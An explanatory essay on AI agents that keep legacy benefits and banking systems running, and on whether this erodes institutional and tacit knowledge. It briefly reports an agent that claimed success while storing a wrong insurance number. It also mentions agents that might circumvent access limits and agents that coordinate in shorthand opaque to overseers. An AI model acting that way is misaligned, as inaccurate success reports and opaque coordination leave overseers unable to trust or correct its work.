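# AI workarounds for legacy systems: lock-in and the loss of institutional knowledge

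## What is the worry about AI workarounds for old systems?

Many banks, insurers and public agencies depend on decades-old software that few of their staff understand. AI models can now operate this software through its screens or patch its code, which lets organisations put off replacing it. People disagree about whether this erodes or helps preserve the human knowledge needed to supervise and eventually replace the software.

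Suppose a clerk in a state benefits office saves every claim form twice. There is no on-screen instruction to do this, but a colleague explained years ago that claims saved only once look fine all day and are missing the next morning. Then the office brings in an AI system to enter the claims. It also learns to save twice, the claims go through, and the clerk moves to other work. A few years later, nobody in the office could tell a new manager that the form needs two saves, let alone why.

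The clerk is an invented example, but this kind of quirk is common. Amazon Science's *How agentic AI helps heal the systems we can’t replace* (2026) describes state agency workflows in which staff enter the same information twice, once for the screen and once for the program that processes it later.

### The system and the people around it

The form belongs to a legacy system, which is old software or hardware that an organisation still depends on and finds hard to change or replace. Age alone does not make a system legacy. The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, revised in August 2026, bases its definition on burden and risk, and sets out seven criteria. A system that meets any one of them counts as legacy. One criterion is a shortage of people with the expertise to manage and maintain the system, so a system can become legacy when someone retires, even if its code hasn't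 changed. An agent that keeps claims moving may help the system meet users' needs, which is the concern of another criterion, without easing the shortage of expertise.

Many legacy systems run on a mainframe, a large central computer that can serve thousands of users at once. As a working definition, IBM's *What is a mainframe?* describes it as the machine businesses use for databases and applications that need more security and availability than smaller computers commonly provide. Mainframe programs are often written in COBOL, a business language whose design began in 1959 and which people at the time saw as a stopgap. COBOL reads a little like English (MOVE x TO y), so a newcomer can often follow a single line, but following a whole program is harder.

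IBM's *Mainframe workloads* (2010) describes two main kinds of mainframe work. Online transactions happen while a user waits, often in a fraction of a second. Batch jobs process data in bulk with no user present. IBM's *Mainframes working after hours* describes a typical night, in which jobs consolidate the day's transactions and produce reports and statements; one scheduled run can involve thousands of jobs in a fixed order. In the clerk's office, the first save meets the screen's requirements, and the second puts the claim where the overnight job will look for it. Real benefits offices work in the same way. The California Government Operations Agency (2020), reviewing the state's unemployment claims, found that processing involved nightly batches, manual review and waiting for claimants to reply. In U.S. Digital Response's *Update systems for new programs*, a state official compares the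 claims staff's green text screen to Oregon Trail, an early computer game.

Saving twice is a workaround. Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, defined a workaround as a goal-driven change to an existing way of working that gets past an obstacle, such as a software fault, a rule or a missing resource. The change can last minutes or years, but it leaves the system's purpose and overall design alone, so a project to redesign the system does not count. Alter also cites a narrower definition from IBM, an action that eases a problem but "does not solve the problem", and objects that some workarounds do solve it. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, found that researchers had not always applied the word to the same phenomena, so the choice of definition matters. IBM's definition fits the clerk and the worry, because the work gets done but the flaw stays. Whole programmes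 can depend on such fixes. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that staff in Missouri's social services department called benefits enrolment "built on workarounds".

Alter treated workarounds as something people do, and listed as an open question when software might design and perform them by itself. That question has become practical with agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools. A computer-use agent clicks and types through a program's screens as a person would, while other agents read and edit the code. An agent that stands between the staff and the old form is also a wrapper, meaning newer software placed over an old system so that people or programs don't have to deal with it directly.

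Knowing that the form needs two saves is a small piece of the office's institutional knowledge, which is what its people and records together hold about how its systems work and why. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on agents in company software development, includes in this the reasons for past design decisions, compliance policies, lessons from earlier breakdowns, and conventions that one team follows but never wrote down. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and may be unable to write down.

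Lock-in occurs when leaving a system costs so much that its owner stays even when a better one exists. Contracts and proprietary data formats can cause it. TechRadar's *When AI inherits your technical debt* argues that the harder problem is often internal, stemming from decades of undocumented customisations and workarounds that no one fully understands. The worry about agents is mainly about this internal lock-in.

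### Five claims in a chain

In full, the worry runs as follows:

1. Agents take over the awkward work that keeps a legacy system going.
2. The people who did that work stop practising it, or leave.
3. No record holds what they knew.
4. Overseeing the agent, or replacing the old system, then calls for knowledge that nobody has.
5. Regaining that knowledge costs more than the organisation can or will pay.

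If all five hold, the organisation is left with a system it can neither supervise properly nor get rid of, but each of them can fail.

Agents may never take over the awkward work completely. If the clerk still handles every claim that the agent cannot, the clerk stays in practice. The organisation may also have its agents work on a replacement and leave the form to people until the new system is ready. Some skills survive years of disuse, and a person can relearn others in an afternoon. Staff also leave for reasons unrelated to AI, and the office would then have lost their knowledge even without the agent.

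The claim about records is stronger than it first looks, because the code records what the system does but is a poor record of why. A later reader could learn from the code that the overnight job ignores claims saved once, and still not know whether somebody intended this as a guard against mistaken entries or just never fixed it.

Replacing an old system also does not always depend on the lost knowledge. A benefits agency could write new software from the law that sets the benefit, then run an equivalence test, feeding the old and new systems the same claims and comparing the results. How serious the worry is depends in large part on how far this approach can go without anyone understanding the old program. The effort needed to regain lost knowledge depends on the available tools, which are changing quickly.

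The worry depends on five claims all being true, so small doubts about each add up. Someone who thinks each claim has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together about a one in three chance. These figures are only an illustration, but they are a reason not to treat the worry as obviously correct. They are not a reason to dismiss it, because most of the claims can be partly true. An agency that loses half of what it knew and pays double to replace its system has suffered real harm, even if the worst outcome never happens.

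Organisations may let this process start because the harm is hidden. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) calls this masking, as part of a five-step account of firms that substitute AI for labour. The output looks right, so managers infer that the AI has replaced the underlying ability and hold back on hiring. Meanwhile, tacit knowledge is lost and apprentices never learn the trade, but managers don't see it. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In the benefits office, the claims go through, so managers see no reason in their figures to keep a clerk in practice. The paper is a conceptual synthesis and does not measure how often this happens.

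AI workarounds can also remove the irritation that leads people to repair a system. Alter describes how an improvised fix can become a routine, and how experience with that routine can then support the case for a planned improvement. A clerk who has to save every form twice may complain until somebody fixes the problem, but an AI agent will keep saving forms twice indefinitely and won't report it unless someone has told it to report such things. This difference shouldn't be overstated, since Alter also cites people who lived with "temporary" fixes for years, and factory operators who stopped engineers from removing one.

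### The opposite view

One argument against this worry is that the people who know the old systems are leaving anyway. *AI for legacy IT redefines how systems are run, not replaced*, from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, describes operations that depend on a small group of experienced, often older operators whose knowledge nobody has documented. *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says that the programmers who built the systems retired years ago and took their knowledge with them, while the documentation fell behind the code. If so, the fair comparison for an office that uses agents is an office where the last clerk who knows about the second save retires next spring, rather than one full of clerks who remember everything.

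On this view, agents are the best chance of preserving the knowledge that remains. An agent has to learn the form's quirks to submit it, and what it learns isn't lost when employees retire. Amazon Science argues that agents can preserve operating knowledge that now exists only in people's memories. *Knowledge Activation* points out that senior engineers have to supply the context an agent cannot infer, so handing work over to agents is also an occasion to write that context down.

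Agents that read code could help more. Anthropic argues that they can go through an entire codebase, trace how data passes from one program to the next, and describe processes that everyone depends on and nobody remembers building. It says modernisation stalled because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it. By making that understanding cheaper, it argues, AI can cut the work from years to quarters, with people still deciding what to move first and whether the tests are good enough. If that is right, several steps in the argument for the worry fail, because there would be a record, staff could consult it, and regaining lost knowledge would cost less. An agency might end up understanding its system better than at any time since the original programmers left.

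Anthropic and Amazon Science are describing technology that their own companies develop, so their confidence needs checking against results. Anthropic presents AI that makes old code cheap to understand as a way to move off COBOL, while Amazon Science, like Oliver Wyman, presents agents as a way to keep running systems that would be too costly or risky to replace. An organisation that believed all three would still have to choose between replacing its old system and keeping it, and that choice might greatly affect how much of its knowledge of the system it retains.

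The worry also depends on what "preserve" means. An agent that has learned to save twice holds the knowledge much as the clerk did, in that the form goes through but nobody else learns anything. If the agent instead writes down that the overnight job skips claims saved only once, a person can read the note, check it against the code and use it in designing a replacement. Having that note breaks the chain, but having only an agent that can do the job may not.

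### The old system, the workaround and the agent

When people complain that nobody understands "the system" any more, they may have any of three things in mind.

One worry is that people will lose knowledge of the old system, such as what the overnight job does with a claim and why the form needs a second save.

Somebody also has to know that the workaround exists. This knowledge is more modest. It includes the fact that someone or something saves the form twice, in what order, and what happens otherwise. Alter notes that workarounds can hide errors that ought to be corrected directly, and a double save that only an agent performs is very hard to notice.

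The benefits office also needs to know what the agent did with a particular claim, on what grounds, and when it is likely to go wrong. *AgentOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system designed around agents, observes that agents that read the pixels on a screen and imitate mouse clicks lose the structured data behind the display, and may fail badly when a layout changes. Using such an agent adds a second workaround to the office's existing one. The double save gets round a flaw in the form, and the imitation of a human user gets round the lack of a proper connection for software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that groups of agents may come to coordinate through shorthand that is efficient for them but hard for people to read, which could leave an organisation unable to meet basic oversight duties.

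A person can understand one of these without understanding the others. The clerk knew the workaround perfectly but may never have heard of a batch job. A retired COBOL programmer might know the job thoroughly but never have seen the form, and an engineer at the AI company may understand only the agent. Evidence that clerks forget a task is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can still read the code, and excellent documentation of the code won't help a supervisor decide whether to trust the agent with a strange claim. Stopping an agent that has gone wrong mainly requires understanding the agent and the workaround. Replacing the old system requires understanding both that system and its workarounds, because the new one must do what they did together.

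### Expensive and infeasible

The final claim in the chain is that regaining the knowledge costs more than the organisation can or will pay. This is weaker than saying that nobody could regain it. Recovery is expensive if enough money, time and skilled people would achieve it, and infeasible if nothing the organisation could gather would be enough.

Writing about legacy systems often blurs the difference between what is impossible and what is too expensive. An earlier British guide, *Commercial and supplier management approach to mitigating and preventing legacy IT*, listed "impossible to update" and "no longer cost-effective" as separate marks of legacy technology. The *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* combines them, describing systems that can no longer be supported or secured "effectively or economically". Oliver Wyman's objections to replacement (cost, time and risk) are mostly about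 expense, and so is Anthropic's account of why modernisation stalled. Amazon Science's phrase "code no one can safely rewrite" sounds more like infeasibility.

As long as the code survives and the machine runs, it is hard to argue that finding out what a program does is infeasible, because somebody can always feed it claims and see what comes out. The reasons for what it does are easier to lose. If only one person knew why the agency wanted a second save, and that person has died, no amount of money will recover the reason, although the agency can still decide afresh whether it wants the rule. An owner who can pay but won't has made a choice, unlike one who cannot pay, and that choice may be sensible if the old system works well enough.

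Time matters here as much as money. A team replacing the system can pay for months of work to find out why the form needs two saves. If a supervisor notices at ten in the evening that the agent has been saving claims only once, and the batch starts at midnight, they have two hours to find out why the second save matters, which may be impossible.

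## How do AI agents work around a system that is not being replaced?

Several layers of software usually sit between a supervisor and an overnight job. Different people added them at different times, mostly to avoid changing the layer underneath. An agent is the newest layer, and its effect on what an organisation knows depends partly on how much the older layers already hide.

### From the mainframe to the screen

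In a common arrangement that Amazon Science describes, staff use a recent web interface that depends on a portal built in the 2000s. The portal relies on a database from the 1990s, which in turn relies on a mainframe. Following one of the clerk's claims up through these layers shows what each one does.

The mainframe program determines whether the claim is payable. It returns a result, such as a payment or a rejection code, but not the rule behind it. Old programs like this usually fail because something around them changes. For example, a new law may create a type of claim that the program has no field for, or an earlier job in the nightly sequence may run late.

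The later database keeps a copy of the results so that staff can look up claims during the day. They may not realise that the figures were last updated in the previous night's run. Problems arise when the copies disagree. For example, a clerk might correct an address in the database, and the mainframe might then overwrite the correction overnight.

The web portal presents the tables as forms with buttons. It hides the difference between saving a claim on the screen and sending it to the overnight job, so nothing on the form explains the second save. According to Amazon Science, a form in such a portal may reset because a job behind it restarted halfway through, or a page may submit, spin and return to where it began with no explanation.

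A portal is a wrapper for people, but organisations also build wrappers for programs, usually with an application programming interface (API), which is a defined way for one program to request something from another. The wrapper translates a modern request into the old format, so the program making the request doesn't have to use that format itself. The wrapper breaks when a request has no equivalent in the old format (a surname longer than the field, for example), or when somebody changes the format without telling the wrapper's owners. Many old systems have no API, or have one that covers only part of what staff do on the screen.

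### Scripts that press the buttons

If a system has no API, its screens may be the only practical way for other software to use it. Robotic process automation (RPA) does this with "robots", scripts that click and type through other programs' screens according to fixed rules, without changing those programs. Instead of the screens, a manager sees the finished work and a list of exceptions, and doesn't need to know which screens the robot used.

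*Robotic Process Automation from the Design-Capital Perspective* (Ruha, Rinta-Kahila and Penttinen, 2023) follows one of these robots at a Finnish engineering company, where Ruha worked in customer service and configured it. The robot compared the contact details on outgoing bills with the company's customer database and a public business register, and ticked a box if everything matched. It had its own account, which could change only that box. An AI agent, unlike a script, might look for a way around such a limit. The robot could clear about 30% of bills and left the rest to staff. In tests on roughly a thousand bills, the team saw no wrong ticks.

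The robot was also fragile. It occupied a whole desktop computer while it ran, and failed if anyone opened another program. A change to the register's web page could have cut it off from the data it needed. The researchers counted the robot as technical debt, meaning added complexity that somebody has to maintain later. They thought the risk was small because staff could take over during a breakdown, provided they kept up their skill at the task.

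The project did record some knowledge. The team began with a detailed description of the billing process. It also collected the many spellings of property managers' names in a spreadsheet lookup table of about 500 rows, which anyone with access to the file could read.

The more robots a company has, the harder they are to track. Oliver Wyman's *RPA And Y2K* warned that business units often write RPA scripts without the central IT department, and so risk adding another disorderly stack on top of the old one. Repairs are also expensive. *Computer use agents*, by Rastogi, Zec and Bodiu, reports that most of what companies spend on RPA goes to engineers who fix broken robots rather than to licences. All three work for Citi Ventures, a bank's investment arm that has an interest in what replaces RPA.

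### Agents that read the screen

A computer-use agent takes a screenshot, interprets it, chooses a click or keystroke, and then takes another screenshot. Earlier learning agents performed poorly outside their training. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, they trained on small artificial interfaces and often overfitted to one layout. Current models can usually interpret an unfamiliar screen.

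Rastogi and colleagues see an agent's ability to find a button that has moved as its main advantage over robotic process automation (RPA). They call the result "modernization without migration", because the bank keeps its 40-year-old terminal application and the agent uses the screen as its API. A bank might want this because replacing its core system can take five years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026).

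Clicking through screens is probably the wrong choice where a good API exists. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that simple agents that sent commands directly to a platform's API matched or outperformed more complex ones, including agents that worked through web pages. The tasks were short, but the result suggests that an organisation able to build a proper API wrapper should consider doing so before using an agent that works through the screen.

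Agents have quickly become better at operating software on screen. OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can complete tasks across several desktop applications. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6，“强拆”App的墙*, a Chinese news article from September 2026, gives scores of 72.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 77.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on average, compared with 75 minutes for OpenAI's previous model. But PYMNTS reported that month that the best AI finished fewer than a third of long, realistic tasks.

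Completion rates don't show whether a failed attempt leaves a wrong entry in the records, which matters a great deal in a benefits office. Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026) measured this separately in *LegacyWorld*. They gave six agents 28 tasks in Windows programs. Many of the tasks, such as adding a patient to a dental practice's records, were in legacy-style software. After each run, they checked the files, database or returned values rather than relying on the agent's report.

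Individual agents completed 3.6% to 78.6% of tasks correctly, and 0% to 35.7% of their tasks ended with unwanted changes or wrong results. The agent with no bad outcomes completed only 3.6% of the tasks, so a good safety record could mean that an agent did almost nothing. In one run, an agent reported adding a new patient and returned plausible details, but it had stored the wrong insurance number.

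Each agent had one try per task, and newer models have overtaken the ones studied, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. The insurance number is still a useful warning. A script that cannot find a field will often stop, and then somebody looks into it. An agent is more likely to find a way to continue, which is its main attraction, but it can do the task wrongly and report success.

An agent that lets an organisation keep its old software can also become hard to change, because it can break when its underlying model is replaced. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed teams behind 20 agents in live or pilot use. Some teams had fitted their instructions and tests so closely to one model's behaviour that a newer model could break the workflow, and they kept the old model running alongside the new one.

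### Amazon's simulated faults

Amazon's AGI Lab trains computer-use agents on simulated copies of old interfaces, according to a March 2026 Amazon Science post. Engineers build these copies, which they call gyms, to include the delays, odd warnings and ordering rules of the real interfaces. The agents practise in them by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task many times, and the training program scores the attempts and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The lab has hundreds of gyms, including imitations of state agencies, airline booking sites, and tax and benefits systems.

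Each exercise focuses on a particular kind of problem. In one, a page submits a form and then returns to its original state, so the agent has to check what the system recorded and re-enter only what is missing. In another, a booking site may drop a traveller's pet from a flight booking without warning. The double-entry exercise has fields that reject data until the agent saves another field, and confirmation steps that look identical but do different things.

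Amazon proposes using an agent with this training as a "synthetic API". A person or program asks for an outcome, such as submitting a claim, and the agent works through the required screens. If the office later replaces its portal, the request can stay the same while the agent adjusts to the new screens. Amazon therefore claims that agents allow gradual modernisation, since the office could change one part at a time without interrupting the work. Amazon's other main claim is that agents preserve operating knowledge.

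The post offers little evidence for either claim. Its one specific result is from a simulated benefits application, where an agent that had added only one dependant went back, corrected the omission and carried on without restarting. That ability is useful, but it doesn't show that an agent can preserve an office's knowledge or help replace its software. The post gives no success rates and describes no customer who has done either. In a separate article, Amazon says that automation becomes useful to companies above 90% reliability. At exactly 90%, a benefits office would have to find and repair 100 of every thousand claims. Amazon also says that skills from one simulated environment transfer to others, but none of the customers named in the article is using an agent on a system that Amazon describes as old.

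The method would teach an agent the second save only if the engineers who build the gym know about the overnight job. In the real office, the effect of a missing save appears the next morning. If the simulation ends when the screen shows a confirmation, an agent that saves once gets full marks and learns that one save is enough. Amazon doesn't explain how its engineers find out about faults like this, but the obvious people to ask are the staff whose knowledge the agent is supposed to preserve.

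OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a similar project, in which OpenAI worked with Ironclad, which makes contract software, to turn contract work into training tasks. Ironclad's engineers are available to answer questions, unlike many of the people who wrote benefits programs in the 1970s.

### Where the rule about the second save goes

Suppose the benefits office now has an agent that reliably saves every claim twice. The rule to save twice could be in several places, and a person can read only some of them.

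| Place | When | What it holds | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's memory | Before | Save twice or the claim is missing by morning | No, but a colleague can ask while the clerk is there |
| Staff notes | Before | The same rule, if somebody wrote it down | Yes |
| Code of the overnight job | Before and after | Which saved record the job picks up | Yes, with the right programming knowledge |
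| Model weights | After | A tendency to save twice on this form | Not in any way that an office could use |
| Prompt (the agent's written instructions) | After | "Save twice", perhaps with the reason | Yes, if the office has access to it |
| Saved instructions | After | Corrections from staff, kept for later runs | Yes, if the office has access to them |
| Logs | After | A record of both saves | Yes, but probably without the reason |

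A rule written in an agent's prompt is as useful to a new manager as a staff note. If the agent learned the rule during training, people have to infer it from the logs or from watching the agent, and they might get it wrong. An engineer who sees the agent save every claim twice could reasonably take the second save for a bug and remove it. A robotic process automation (RPA) script is better than a trained agent in this respect, because anyone can read the extra step in the script.

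Teams currently put most of what an agent needs to know where people can read it. In 14 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, teams used off-the-shelf models without further training. In their wider survey, people had written the prompts for 79% of deployed agents, sometimes with an AI model's help. But about half of the agents had prompts of under 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is less than a page. That may be enough for a narrow task, but it can't hold much of what experienced staff know. A few agents had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, and a reader might struggle to tell which of those instructions still mattered.

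An agent's performance also depends on who writes its instructions. Reintjes and colleagues compared expert-written prompts with prompts that an AI model generated from a screen recording of an expert. With the generated prompts, the best agent's correct completions fell from 78.6% to 50.0%. Three other agents also did worse, one did the same and one improved slightly. Recordings can miss keyboard shortcuts, brief messages and the expert's unstated assumptions. If the benefits office filmed its clerk in the week before retirement, the recording would show the two saves, but the clerk would still have to explain the reason for them.

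Saved instructions are already in commercial use. Anthropic's *Duvo automates enterprise operations across legacy systems with Claude* describes a startup whose agents ask a person to approve risky actions and save the answer for future runs. Anthropic says the system gradually accumulates judgment that used to exist only in people's heads. This could benefit the customer, provided its staff can read the stored decisions and take them to a new vendor. Anthropic's account doesn't cover either point.

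### Agents that work on the code

The agents above take over clerks' work by logging in to an old system and using its screens. Other agents take over programmers' work by reading and editing the system's code. Either kind could lack information the other has, much like the clerk and the retired COBOL programmer.

Some work falls between the two. Oliver Wyman describes agents that help run old systems by resolving incidents, managing releases and looking after batch jobs, while engineers review their recommendations and approve risky actions. Here the operators' knowledge is at stake.

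An agent that only operates an old system's screens leaves its code unchanged, but one that works on the code can help replace the system rather than prolong its life. Cisco, for example, is using AI to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026).

### How common they are

Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations use each kind of agent on legacy systems. The best figures on deployed agents in general come from Pan and colleagues, who between July and October 2025 surveyed people building 86 systems in live or pilot use. Finance and banking was among the most common fields, at 44% of the systems whose field was reported. That is a share of the surveyed systems, not of banks, and it may not hold more widely because the researchers found respondents largely through events for agent developers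 and their own networks. The survey also didn't separate agents that operate screens from agents that maintain code.

About 68% of these agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. If that is typical of benefits offices, staff will still see much of the work, although approving a claim doesn't give them the same practice as entering one. Old systems appear in the study mainly as an obstacle. In five of the 20 cases, difficulty connecting to them under existing security and compliance rules limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

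*From Benchmarks to Business Impact* (2026), an account of IBM's pilot of a computer-using agent, describes evidence of such general-purpose agents in companies as limited. More named cases have appeared since, mostly from companies that sell the technology. The most detailed is Duvo's work for Rohlik Group, an online grocer. Duvo's agents use the same screens as Rohlik's staff to track prices and chase suppliers, and Anthropic reports annualised savings of more than €2.8 million within three months. Rohlik had never managed to do some of this work regularly, such as continuous price monitoring. Automating neglected work threatens institutional knowledge less than automating work that staff already do, because staff have no practised skill to lose.

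In November 2026, OpenAI described agents from the company Shield that navigate old portals for IT technicians. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) names Cigna Healthcare and CVS Health among the organisations it is working with. One use is copying information from a patient's record into an insurer's separate portal, which is close to what the clerk does.

Named examples of banks and benefits agencies using agents this way are harder to find, even though the worry centres on them. Rastogi and colleagues list promising uses in finance, including credit card applications and disputed payments, but don't name a bank that uses an agent for them. The technology is available to banks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* advertises a model that can work through applications with no API, although at launch a company's administrators had to switch it on.

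### Did earlier screen automation delay replacement?

Robotic process automation (RPA) offers a precedent, and its sellers were open about its appeal as a way to delay replacing old systems. UiPath's *RPA as a Solution to Your Legacy Needs* (2014) told IT executives who dreaded replacing an old system that total replacement was no longer the only option. Consulting firm West Monroe's *RPA Technology Debt in Healthcare* recommended RPA to health insurers to "allay business pressure to modernize and evolve" and to buy time to find a better solution. These documents are good evidence that some people bought or sold RPA to put off replacement, but they don't show what the insurers did with the time.

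Researchers do not seem to have measured whether robotic process automation (RPA) delays the replacement of old systems. A useful study would compare organisations with similar old systems, some with RPA and some without, to see which replaced their systems sooner. Even then, RPA might go along with late replacement without causing it, because an organisation that has already decided to keep its old system has more reason than most to buy RPA software.

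RPA can also be part of a replacement. *Migrating Monoliths to Microservices Integrating Robotic Process Automation into the Migration Approach* (Bamberger and Körber, 2022) includes it in a method for splitting one large application into smaller, separate services. Pega, a software company, says some of its customers won't build a robot until they have planned when to retire it. A benefits office could require the same plan before its agent enters any claims, and could keep a list of the quirks the agent handles, starting with the second save.

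## Why is some knowledge of a system never written down?

A benefits office that lists the quirks its agent handles can include only those that somebody has noticed and can put into words. Philosophers, sociologists and at least one computer scientist have tried to work out what such a list leaves out. Some of their most detailed cases come from nuclear weapons laboratories, which have money, very capable staff and strong reasons not to forget things. If these laboratories lose knowledge anyway, a benefits office should expect to lose some too.

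### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, developed the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and 1960s. He summarized it as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how we do it. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Polanyi also had a political motive. If research depends on knowledge that only researchers can have, government officials can't plan it. That conclusion suited Polanyi, but his observation about faces is still right.

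Polanyi's remark covers cases that call for different remedies. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, separated three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge stays unwritten only because of how people deal with one another. Someone keeps a secret, assumes that a colleague already knows, or doesn't realise that one of their habits matters. People could write down any particular piece of this knowledge once they saw the need.

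Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. A physicist can write down how a bicycle stays upright, and an engineer can build a machine that follows the description, but a person can't learn to ride just by reading it.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Cycling through traffic, for example, requires a sense of what local drivers expect, which people pick up by living among them. Collins thought that machines couldn't acquire this knowledge because they don't take part in social life. Language models have since learned a lot from text alone about how people use words, so his claim now looks too strong, at least for customs that leave traces in writing.

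The clerk in the benefits office had all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Knowing to save each claim twice was relational, since a colleague could have written it down in one line. The clerk's speed on the form was partly somatic, and a sense of which unusual claims a supervisor would want to see was collective. The distinction matters because much of what an office loses when someone retires is probably relational, and a few conversations would have saved it, even though the word "tacit" can suggest that nothing can be done.

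Even relational knowledge can be hard to pass on, though. In the early 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and the successful teams all had contact with people who had already built one. Dennis describes the same pattern among early builders of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. The Berkeley group that invented it published many papers, but the physicist Merle Tuve still brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington.

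### Naur's theory of a program

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main thing programmers produce is a theory of the program, and that the code and documents are secondary. By "theory" he meant an understanding that lets programmers explain how the program relates to the work it supports, justify each of its parts, and see how best to make a change.

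In the essay's main example, one group had written a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger programming language. They had the code, full documentation including a discussion of the design, and advice from the first group. Even so, they repeatedly proposed patches that would have ruined the design, although the compiler already had features that made the patches unnecessary and the documentation discussed those features at length. The first group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple changes that fit the design. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the first group's advice, Naur could still see the original structure, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

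Naur concluded that a program is alive while a team that holds its theory is in charge of it, and dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can keep running and giving useful results. Staff in a benefits office might not notice a problem until the law changed and no one knew where to change the code.

Naur considered it strictly impossible to rebuild the theory from documents alone. He advised the owner of a dead program to consider discarding the code and letting a new team solve the original problem afresh. This is surprising advice for the owner of a legacy system, because it makes lost knowledge a reason to replace the system rather than leave it alone.

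Naur's claim that it is impossible to understand a program from its documents alone goes further than his evidence, which consists mainly of the compiler and one industrial monitoring system he knew about. Programmers do take over strangers' code, but they do it slowly, and they rely on more than documents: they run the code, change things and see what breaks. The essay is more convincing on the narrower point that documentation can fail even when it contains the relevant information. The second group had the relevant pages and didn't see that they applied, so it is not obvious that more documentation would have helped, including the sort that AI models now write from code.

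### Could the world forget how to build nuclear weapons?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in a 1995 article, later a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that some of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons could be lost, even though people often say the weapons cannot be uninvented. They expected explicit knowledge, such as physics textbooks and diagrams, to survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but skills decay without practice. If nobody designed or built a bomb for about two generations, they argued, the tacit knowledge might disappear, and a country that wanted a bomb would in a sense have to reinvent it, even if it had the old diagrams.

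Part of their evidence was that the first bomb makers badly underestimated the job. By early 1943 physicists had the basic idea of the bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who went on to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, had guessed in 1942 that three experienced people and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Many worked on practical problems that the physicists had barely considered, such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles.

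MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers were simulating explosions with programs of up to a million lines. They said these programs were approximations, and that it took experience to know which parts to trust. New designers needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write all of this down in a secret textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". Production also relied on judgement. Designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to decide whether a nick or scratch on some part mattered.

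The last part of the evidence was that the Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to build the bomb than the United States had. If diagrams were enough, copying should have been much faster than inventing. The Soviet Union set out to copy the American plutonium bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, and took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five, although more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The British could list the bomb's components very clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode.

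The timings are weaker evidence than they look, as MacKenzie and Spinardi admitted. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The first tests by countries other than the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is a problem for the theory that this knowledge is hard to transfer. Livermore's early failures are also weaker evidence than they look. Its first two bombs, in 1953, failed embarrassingly despite its access to Los Alamos's documents, but it had deliberately tried something new instead of copying a design that worked.

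The interviews are also imperfect evidence. Some of the designers' statements came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and the claim that only people with experience of tests could judge a weapon helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi answered that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. Another problem is that most of the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons, and cruder ones may need much less judgement. Later builders also know that a bomb is possible, which saves them from giving up too early, and the nuclear power industry keeps some of the relevant skills alive. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

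Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes how the American government had already tested something like this in the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. They worked part-time for three years. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary took the description to experienced bomb designers, who calculated the result. They submitted their design in 1967, and a weapons designer eventually told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

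This is good evidence that clever people can design a basic bomb without an apprenticeship. It does less to challenge the argument about production, the stage that gave the Soviet and British teams so much trouble, because the three physicists never had to cast any plutonium. They also received answers from people who had the experience they lacked. But the physicists were free to use any design that worked, while the Soviet and British teams had given up that freedom by setting out to reproduce a particular bomb. Naur's advice to start afresh relies on the same freedom. A benefits agency has it if the agency only needs to pay people what the law says, but not if other systems depend on everything the old program happens to do.

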